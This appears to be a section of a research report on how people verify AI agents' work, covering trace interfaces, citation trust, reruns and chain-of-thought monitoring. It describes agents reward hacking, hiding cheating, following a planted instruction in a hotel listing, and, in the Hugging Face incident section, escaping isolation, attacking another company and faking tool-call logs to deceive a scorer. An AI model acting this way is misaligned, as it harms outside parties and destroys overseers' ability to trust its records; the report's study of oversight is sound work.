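The language model selected 227 pages from the 96 runs. The researchers had labelled 80.2% of these as evidence (precision), and the selection included 86.3% of all the evidence pages (recall), so the model picked about 45 unnecessary pages and missed about 29 evidence pages. Of the highlighted passages, 84% were valid. Some of the others weren't visible on the page because the model had mistaken the agent's reasoning for page content.

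The instructions to the model also exclude abandoned plans and blocked pages. This shortens the display, but it removes some of the information that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants had asked for about what the agent had looked for and not found. HANSEL does make it clear when an answer has no supporting page. In one run, the agent named a wheelchair-accessible bar near a museum from its general knowledge. HANSEL would display no evidence pages for that answer, which should make a user suspicious.

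### Faster checks in a second experiment

Zhang and colleagues then tested HANSEL with 14 participants from a range of academic fields. Each checked eight answers, alternating between HANSEL and a standard interface that showed the answer and its source links. Both interfaces included the agent's step-by-step log. Four of the answers were wrong, and participants had to submit the right answer, not just reject the wrong one.

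| Measure | Standard interface | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Average time when participants submitted the right answer | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Right answers submitted, all tasks | 42 of 56 | 46 of 56 |
| Right answers submitted when the agent was wrong | 17 of 28 | 19 of 28 |
| Average confidence (1 to 7) | 4.8 | 6.1 |

The time saving was statistically significant and about as large when the researchers included trials that ended in a wrong answer. Participants also reported less effort. Screen recordings help explain this. With the standard interface, people switched between the log and a separate browser, where they repeated the agent's searches by hand. With HANSEL, they finished half of their successful checks without leaving the interface, compared with 2 of 42 with the standard one.

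Accuracy did not differ significantly, but confidence rose by more than a point. Some participants started their own investigation from the evidence pages, while others mainly confirmed that the agent had taken the expected actions, then accepted its answer. Participants in the Magentic-UI studies showed a similar trust in processes that looked reasonable.

The setting probably encouraged more checking than usual, because a researcher watched each session and had asked for correct answers. Participants controlled the interface remotely through Zoom, which may have slowed them down, and everyone did the tasks in the same order.

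### Branching a coding run

Coding runs can be long, and a developer may want to correct one before it finishes. Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of coding agents for *From Watching to Steering*. Most reviewed the work only at the end. They doubted the agents' summaries and preferred to see actions and results. They also disliked having to choose between letting a mistaken run continue and starting over.

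VibeTrace, the system developed from these interviews, turns a run into a branching diagram. Each node is a recorded action, such as reading a file or running a command. An icon shows the type of action, the node's size reflects how long it took, and failed actions appear in red. Clicking a node opens its log entry.

The developer can also fork the run, which means returning to an earlier action and continuing from there with new instructions. This reduces the work lost to an error if they find it in time. One user asked for a web application that suggests meals, and the agent chose a visual style without consulting him. He went back to the point just before the agent started building and told it to settle the design with him first. The fork kept their earlier discussion of features, so he didn't have to repeat it.

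To test the diagrams, Yan and colleagues gave 20 people ten multiple-choice questions about recorded runs, five with VibeTrace and five with the coding agent's ordinary log. The questions asked what the agent had done, where an error occurred or what had caused it. Participants answered 95% of the questions correctly with VibeTrace and 76% with the log. They took an average of 44 seconds with VibeTrace and 100 with the log.

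The benefit was larger than in either of the other projects, but the task was different. Participants here answered questions about a trace, whereas those in the other studies had to decide whether a finished answer was right. A failed command is easy to find when it is red, but an estimated ticket price would look like any other node because no tool reported an error. The result is good evidence that diagrams help developers follow a run and diagnose visible failures, but it doesn't show that they help people find errors that nothing has flagged.

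### How often readers open citations

A citation is usually the easiest record to check, since the reader only has to click, but few readers do. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analyses browsing records from March 2025 for 900 American adults who had agreed to be tracked. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI summary. People clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits to pages with a summary.

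They also clicked on ordinary search results less often when the page had a summary (8% of visits) than when it didn't (15%). This might be because searches that produce summaries tend to be longer and are more often phrased as questions. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, reanalysed the same data and adjusted for these features and for individual habits. The difference remained, but they note that observational data can't show that the summaries caused it.

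Google disputed the findings, objecting to "a flawed methodology" and a set of searches it considered unrepresentative, according to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half* (2025). The count is limited because the researchers repeated the searches in April, when some summaries may have changed, and counted clicks on only the first three cited sources. Even if the true rate were several times higher, readers would open a source for only a small minority of summaries.

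This isn't necessarily careless. A wrong answer about the length of a film does almost no harm, so even a ten-second check may not be worth the time. Pew's overall figure doesn't separate such searches from questions about medicines or taxes, where a check would often be worthwhile.

People also rarely open sources when someone has asked them to judge an answer. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to use nine chatbots and evaluate the accuracy of the answers, but didn't mention the references. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, with a click rate of about 12% and a mouse-hover rate of about 22%. Satisfaction with most of the chatbots was still above 4 out of 5. The students may have read some source names without moving the mouse, so the click and hover rates could understate their attention to the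 references.

### Trust in citations that nobody opens

A citation can affect readers even if they don't open it. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested this with 303 people. Each participant asked ten questions of their choice and rated how much they trusted ChatGPT's short answers. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. Some participants got citations taken from the top results of a web search for the answer, while others got random links that had come up for other people's questions.

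Participants gave higher trust ratings to answers with citations than to answers without, even when the links were random, although random links raised trust less than relevant ones. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. Participants used the mouse to inspect citations on only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (9.8%).

Participants trusted the answers they had checked less than the ones they hadn't. This could be because people with doubts check more, or because some participants found a link that was irrelevant to the question. The experiment assigned citations at random but let participants choose whether to check them, so it can't show which explanation is right.

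Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment with 4,927 participants chosen to represent US adults. They used text from Google's AI summaries on nine questions, such as how often adults need vaccines, and randomly varied how they presented it. Reference links increased trust in the text and willingness to share it. Links that were broken, invalid or made up increased trust as much as valid ones.

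Links raised trust in both experiments, but bad links raised it less in only one of them. This may be because Ding and colleagues' random links often pointed to websites on an unrelated subject, which participants could notice from the address. A made-up link, by contrast, can look suitable until someone opens it.

The presence of citations is a poor guide to whether an answer is right. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compares six chatbots on questions about the news. GPT-5 gave citations in 98% of its answers and was correct 85% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro gave them in 85% and was correct 94% of the time. Across all six, citation rate and accuracy were not significantly related, though six chatbots are too few to rule out a modest relationship. The measurements of citation support also show that many links don't back up the answers they accompany.

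### Is accountability an illusion?

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that listing and summarising an agent's steps creates "an illusion of accountability" and doesn't adequately help people verify the agent's work. If they are right, a company could point to an agent's traces as proof that users can oversee it, even though most users would miss its errors.

The study's own results support part of this. Participants who knew an answer might be wrong, and had the full trace and several minutes to examine it, accepted nearly half of the wrong answers. Outside a study, they would probably look less carefully. One participant said they could switch their brain off when using such systems.

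But none of the experiments with traces included a group without a trace, so they can't show whether a trace leaves users worse off than a final report alone, which typically mentions only a fraction of what the agent did. In the HANSEL study, people using the standard interface followed the log to repeat the agent's searches and corrected 17 of 28 wrong answers. The log clearly helped them, though some might have corrected the answers without it.

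The evidence for an illusion is stronger for citations than for traces, because the citation experiments had a comparison group. People trusted the same kind of answer more when it had links that supported nothing than when it had no links. For traces, the best evidence is that confidence rose in both the Magentic-UI and HANSEL studies without a clear improvement in accuracy.

The time savings are still valuable. In half an hour, a person can finish 10 checks of 168 seconds or 13 checks of 130 seconds. Suppose again that the agent is wrong 5% of the time and that a check catches two-thirds of its errors. A 168-second check saves time on average if a missed error would waste more than 84 minutes. For a 130-second check, that threshold falls to 65 minutes, so a user with a better display has good reason to check more of the agent's work.

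Whether people would do so is unknown, because participants in each of these studies were told which answers to check. In daily use, extra confidence could lead people to check less often, and a modest drop would be enough to cancel the benefit. If the quicker display led someone to check 10 answers instead of 13, they would catch no more errors than with the slower one.

Zhang and colleagues suggest marking the types of claims that are often wrong, or having users inspect particular evidence before they accept an answer. Warnings also need testing, because when Li and Aral coloured parts of an answer to show how certain the AI was, people trusted the answer less whether the certainty was high or low.

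A simpler improvement would be to base ticks on checks by ordinary software instead of on the agent's own text. A requirement would get a tick if the software confirmed it in the log or in the system the agent changed, and a question mark otherwise. For the pizza order, the software would count the items in the cart and find two instead of three.

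## What the records do not show: why the system acted

A log can be complete, unaltered and easy to read without showing why the agent acted as it did. For example, an agent has to book a room near a conference venue for Friday night, and the harness records three calls.

| Time | Tool call | Result (shortened) |
|---|---|---|
| 09:10:04 | Search for hotels near the venue | Hotel A €90, hotel B €94, hotel C €120 |
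| 09:10:09 | Open hotel A's page | Room available, no refunds |
| 09:10:15 | Book hotel A | Booking confirmed |

Hotel A is the cheapest of the three and the first in the list, and its description contains an instruction for AI assistants to choose it. An agent would book hotel A, and could leave exactly this log, whether it compares prices, takes the first suitable result, or follows instructions it finds on web pages.

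The difference between these agents affects the next booking, though it may not matter to the guest who stays at hotel A on Friday. If hotel A raises its price to €130, the agent that compares prices will switch to hotel B, while the other two will keep booking hotel A.

A log helps to distinguish two reasons only if one of them makes that log more likely than the other does. Bayes' rule expresses this as

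odds after reading the log = odds before × P(log | reason 1) / P(log | reason 2)

where P(log | reason 1) is the probability that an agent with the first reason would produce this log. If all three reasons produce the hotel log equally often, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same.

An extra call that sorted the results by price would be more informative. Say a reader starts with probabilities of 70% for price, 20% for list order and 10% for the planted line. The reader expects an agent that cares about price to sort the results in 80% of runs, and the other agents to do so in 10%. After seeing the sort, the reader should raise the probability of price to 95% and lower list order to 3% and the planted line to 2%. So logs do contain some evidence about reasons. But the 80% and 10% figures are the reader's own assumptions, and they would be wrong for an agent that always sorts by price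 and then obeys the planted line.

### Options, influences and goals

A log has no entry for an option the agent never acted on. Hotel D, at €80, might be on a second page of results that the agent never opened. The agent may have considered opening that page and decided against it, or it may never have considered it. The log would be the same in both cases, because neither involves a tool call.

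Influences on an agent's choice are harder to identify than its actions, even when the log contains both. The harness may have saved the planted line with the rest of the search results, but that doesn't show that the line affected the choice. An agent can read many thousands of words in a run, and most of them have no effect on a particular choice. Other influences may be missing from the log, such as a standing instruction from the operator to favour hotels that pay a commission, or a tendency from training to pick whatever comes first.

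Goals are the least visible in a log, because a goal concerns what an agent would do across many situations and a log covers only one. OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it exactly and received a reward. On a task without such a shortcut, an agent that wanted only the reward might produce a log that looks just like one from an agent trying to write good software.

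### Running the task again with one change

Reasons that lead to the same action in one situation often lead to different actions in another, so a developer can tell them apart by changing one feature of the search results and running the agent again.

| Change to the search results | Agent that compares prices | Agent that takes the first result | Agent that obeys the planted line |
|---|---|---|---|
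| None | Books A | Books A | Books A |
| Swap hotels A and B in the list | Books A | Books B | Books A |
| Raise hotel A's price to €130 | Books B | Books A | Books A |
| Delete the planted line | Books A | Books A | Depends on its other reasons |

*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) gives the definition behind such tests. A change to the input causes an outcome if the outcome occurs with the change and would not occur without it, with the model, the problem and everything else held fixed. The source-removal tests for citations apply the same idea to a single retrieved page. The definition covers only outcomes, so it excludes influences that alter the model's reasoning but not its final choice.

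A model's output is partly random, so one run of each version isn't enough to show whether the order of the list affects the booking. Suppose the developer runs the original task 40 times and the version with hotels A and B swapped another 40 times. The agent books hotel A in 36 of the original runs and 12 of the swapped runs, a fall from 90% to 30%. The 95% confidence interval for this fall is about 43 to 77 percentage points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, and the order of the list clearly matters.

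Something besides position also affected the agent's choices. If the agent responded only to position, hotel A should have received at most about 10% of the bookings once hotel B took first place. Hotel A received 30%, perhaps because of its price or the planted line.

The user may want to know whether one particular booking depended on the order of the list. Out of every 100 runs, about 90 would book hotel A with the original list. At most 30 of those 90 would still book it after the swap, so the order was decisive in at least 60 of them, or 67%. Only 70 of the 100 runs would book another hotel after the swap, so the order was decisive in at most 70 of the 90, or 78%. Even if the 90% and 30% are exactly right, they show only that the chance that this booking depended on the order is between 67% and 78%.

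Researchers can get closer to explaining individual runs if they control the model's random choices. Fayyazi and colleagues did this in their tests of unauthorised actions by giving both versions of each task the same random seed, the number from which software derives such choices. They could then attribute any difference in behaviour to the one fact they had changed. Users of a commercial assistant usually can't set the seed.

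### Where reruns fall short

The test of list order took 80 runs, and testing the price and the planted line separately would take another 80 if the developer reuses the 40 original runs. If each run takes five minutes and costs €0.50, all 160 would take more than 13 hours of running time and cost €80, nearly the price of the room. That might be worthwhile for a company that makes thousands of bookings, but not for a single traveller.

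Small effects take many more runs to detect. The developer would need about 200 runs of each version to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80%. With ten runs of each, the expected difference is one booking, which could easily be due to chance.

Changing one feature at a time can also miss influences that duplicate each other, as sources do when they repeat the same fact. If the low price and the planted line are each enough to make the agent choose hotel A, removing only one won't change the choice, so the developer has to remove both together. The developer also has to think of the right change to test. Someone who never noticed the planted line might test the price and the order, find that neither matters, and still not know what does.

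Rerunning the task on the real site would also repeat its effects, as with the kettle order. Forty runs would leave the user with 36 non-refundable bookings at hotel A. The developer can use a simulated booking site instead, but the agent may behave differently there, particularly if it recognises the simulation. Prices and descriptions on real sites change between runs, and the company that provides the model may have withdrawn it by the time somebody asks why the agent acted as it did.

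### What written reasoning adds

Narrated reasoning can save much of this work. If the model had written "The description says assistants should choose hotel A, so I'll book that", the developer could go straight to the planted line. For this reason, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends using chains of thought as evidence about the causes of incidents. In one of its examples, an OpenAI agent cheated in an evaluation by skipping the tests that its program had to pass, and the strategy was evident from the agent's reasoning.

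The reasoning can be useful in this way without fully explaining how the model works. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes three properties that people often confuse. Monitorability is whether a reader can use the reasoning to detect that the model is doing something dangerous. Faithfulness is whether the text reflects the model's actual reasoning. Thought-response consistency is whether the text matches what the model then does. An agent that concludes it should book hotel B but books hotel A is inconsistent in this sense.

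*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that some monitoring should be possible because, on sufficiently hard tasks, a model needs its written text as working memory. It can't carry out a long plan without writing parts of it down, so a reader has a chance of seeing the plan. The paper's 41 authors come from competing companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as independent research groups and the UK government.

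This argument applies only to actions that require written reasoning. A model can pick the first hotel in a list without working anything out, so a preference for the first result may not show up in the text. The argument also fails if the model writes its reasoning in a form people can't read, or learns to do more of it internally.

### Reading the actions or the reasoning

Researchers have compared what a reader, usually a second language model called a monitor, can detect from an agent's actions and from its reasoning. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used monitors to look for cheating on programming tasks. A monitor that saw the agent's reasoning caught 95% of the cheating, while one that saw only the actions caught 60%.

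*Monitoring Monitorability*, which Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published in December 2025, extended the comparison to a wider set of tests. Some work like the hotel reruns. The researchers add something to a question, such as a hint, and check whether it changes the model's answer. The monitor then has to judge from the text whether it did. A good monitor must also avoid false alarms, since one that flagged every answer would never miss a case. Across the tests, monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those limited to actions and final answers, though they still made mistakes.

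*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) finds the same pattern in looped models, which pass their internal data through the same layers several times before producing each word. Monitors that saw only the final answer did much worse than those that saw the complete text or only the reasoning. On some tasks, the gap grew with the number of passes.

In several examples, the extra passes made the final answer shorter. It no longer mentioned the cue that the researchers had added to the question, even though they had asked the model for a brief explanation. The reasoning still made the connection explicit. The paper presents these examples as illustrations and not as a representative sample, but they show that "actions alone" can mean different things. Here the term included any explanation the model gave in its answer. A monitor that saw only a list of tool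 calls would have had even less information.

How much a monitor gains from reading an agent's reasoning depends on what it is looking for. The actions show whether an agent deleted a file, and its stated intentions would add little. The tests above mostly concern cheating or hidden influences, where the same action can have an innocent explanation. Fayyazi and colleagues forecast unauthorised actions well from the model's internal signals, but monitors that read the text did as well or slightly better once the agent had written out its plan.

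### Influences that models didn't mention

The best-known evidence against relying on written reasoning comes from an experiment at Anthropic, reported in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought a certain answer was correct. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, and the researchers checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned the hint.

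Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in about 39%. Newer models have replaced both, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. The method is still useful because it identifies the hint's influence by changing the input, without relying on the model's account of itself.

These low figures are compatible with the 95% in the cheating tests. A model can adopt a professor's answer without writing anything down, whereas cheating on a programming task usually takes several steps, which the model has reason to plan in writing. The two experiments also measure different things. Chen and colleagues counted how often the model acknowledged the hint, while a monitor can sometimes infer an influence from an odd step in the reasoning.

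The hint experiment mainly limits what a reader can conclude when an agent's reasoning doesn't mention an influence. Suppose planted text influences 20% of an agent's bookings, and the agent's reasoning mentions the text for a quarter of those bookings and no others. A mention then shows the reader the likely cause of a booking, but the lack of one lowers the chance that the text influenced it only from 20% to about 16%.

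Many users have no reasoning to read. Only 11.5% of the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied contained any reasoning text, and its median length was 40 characters.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI tested two models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in finding and exploiting security flaws. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators could use logs to establish much of what the agents did, but they needed other evidence to work out why, and the reasons are still only partly understood.

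Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstruct the attack. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a fuller account, in which Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July and sorted them into some 6,280 groups. Hugging Face was more cautious about the motive, writing that "as far as we were able to infer", the attacker was trying to steal the solutions to the exercises.

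OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 gives a similar explanation, that the agents looked for solutions online instead of doing the exercises as intended. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated on OpenAI's premises with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes instead that the agents seemed to care more about how the automatic scorer worked than about stealing answers.

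METR based this on about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning, and on more than 70,000 messages and files they had exchanged. The agents had already worked out how to produce the required answers. But the records showed that, after reading a research paper about ExploitGym, they believed the scorer would also examine how they had obtained an answer and reject one obtained in the wrong way. As METR understands it, OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed.

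An agent might search private test data to find the answers, which is the more obvious explanation, or to learn whether the scorer will accept answers it already has. The actions in Hugging Face's log fit both explanations. METR found evidence for the second in the reasoning and messages.

The evidence about why the agents acted is still uncertain. METR had an AI model identify the motives that 100 agents expressed when they joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. An agent could express more than one motive.

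| Apparent motive | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the exercise, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever was available | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The counts add up to 367, or nearly four motives per agent, and at least 86 agents must have had both of the first two. When the model had to assign each agent a main motive, it assigned the scorer to about 60% and solutions or records of other runs to about 30%. METR warns that these two were often hard to tell apart, because an agent might want the record of another run for reasons other than finding a solution. So OpenAI and Hugging Face weren't wrong to mention solutions, and the disagreement is about which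 motive mattered most.

METR also had no time to check the classifications in detail. GPT-5.6 Sol, which made them, was one of the two models in the attack and accounted for about 5% of the agents. METR found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and couldn't rule out that it had sometimes been deliberately misleading. Outsiders can't easily repeat the analysis, because OpenAI allowed METR to publish only thirty snippets of the original reasoning and METR had to paraphrase the rest.

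Some of the agents' behaviour supports METR's interpretation. One agent that coordinated many others wrote that it hoped Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the software in its exercise. It assigned agents to look for a connection, and when they found none, it seemed to lose interest in the attack, as one would expect if it had meant what it wrote. However, its transcript ends shortly afterwards, so it may have run out of time.

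### What comparisons could add

Some evidence about causes came from comparing exercises rather than interpreting the agents' reasoning. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 exercises (22%) had never been solved by any model. These made up 93% of the exercises that the agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved exercise was therefore about 47 times as likely to appear there as a solved one.

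This strongly suggests that impossible or nearly impossible exercises led the agents to look for other ways to succeed. It is weaker evidence than a rerun with one change would be, because the exercises also differed in other ways. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they were allowed to work, and hard exercises may have kept them working longer.

Nobody could properly rerun the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution against another attack, but it meant that nobody could test whether the agents would still go after Hugging Face if the instructions made clear that there was no second check.

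OpenAI created a new test of how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model has ChatGPT's usual harness and system prompt. Because the comparison changes the harness and the prompt together, it doesn't show how much each contributes. It also doesn't show whether the agents in July were mainly looking for solutions or for information about the scorer.

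### When the log was false and the reasoning was candid

The agents' reasoning in this case was sometimes more accurate than the log. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, in which an agent had faked part of its tool-call record, so that the transcript showed one command when the agent had run another. The agents were trying to find a way to deceive the scorer they believed would read their transcripts.

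The agents made much less effort to disguise their reasoning. Many wrote openly that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and one justified continuing by saying that the exercise was impossible and its peers were doing the same. METR suspects this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on the models' reasoning, so the agents may not have been concerned about a scorer reading it.

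All the faked calls METR found were small, obvious tests, but it can't rule out better-hidden ones. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. But METR found altered outputs in the transcripts it received. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the organisations mean different copies of the logs.

The agents' openness was also limited as evidence. METR found that agents often wrote about getting past automatic security checks, but it found only rare and weak examples of them writing about hiding from people. This may mean that they seldom tried to hide from people. But the hint experiment gives a reason to be careful about drawing conclusions from what agents don't write, and METR doesn't rule out that its searches missed clearer cases.

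### Relying on records or keeping the reasoning

The case for relying on records rather than the model's explanations is strong. The model writes its own reasoning, readers can't directly check whether it is accurate, and a sensible-looking explanation can make them less inclined to check the work. Many decisions don't require an explanation. A bank can find out whether an agent exceeded a payment limit by comparing the amount with the limit, whatever the agent's reason was. Explanations may also become less reliable if developers train models to produce reasoning that looks good. When Baker and colleagues penalised an agent for reasoning that revealed its cheating, it learned to cheat without revealing it.

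The argument for keeping the reasoning is that it is one of the few sources of evidence about motives. It can also be available before the agent acts. A monitor that reads an agent's plan to delete a folder can stop the deletion, while a log records the deletion only once the folder is gone. Korbak and colleagues call this opportunity "fragile", so they want developers to consider how their training choices affect whether people can still read the reasoning. In the Hugging Face investigation, discarding the reasoning because it might be false would have made the agents' mistaken belief about the scorer much harder to discover.

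A reader can combine the two positions by using the reasoning to form an explanation and then testing it against other evidence. An admission usually deserves more weight than a respectable reason. A model that followed the planted line might still write that hotel A was cheapest, because a user would expect that answer. It is less likely to claim falsely that it followed an instruction in the hotel's description.

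In the hotel case, the developer could start with the agent's explanation that it chose the lowest price. The log confirms that hotel A was the cheapest, so the explanation is possible but not proven. The developer could then run the agent on a simulated site, first raising hotel A's price and then deleting the planted line. If the agent still picks hotel A at €130 but picks another hotel when the line is deleted, the developer should stop the agent from obeying text in hotel descriptions. If it picks hotel A in both tests and switches only when the order of the results changes, it would be better to start by shuffling the results before the agent reads them.
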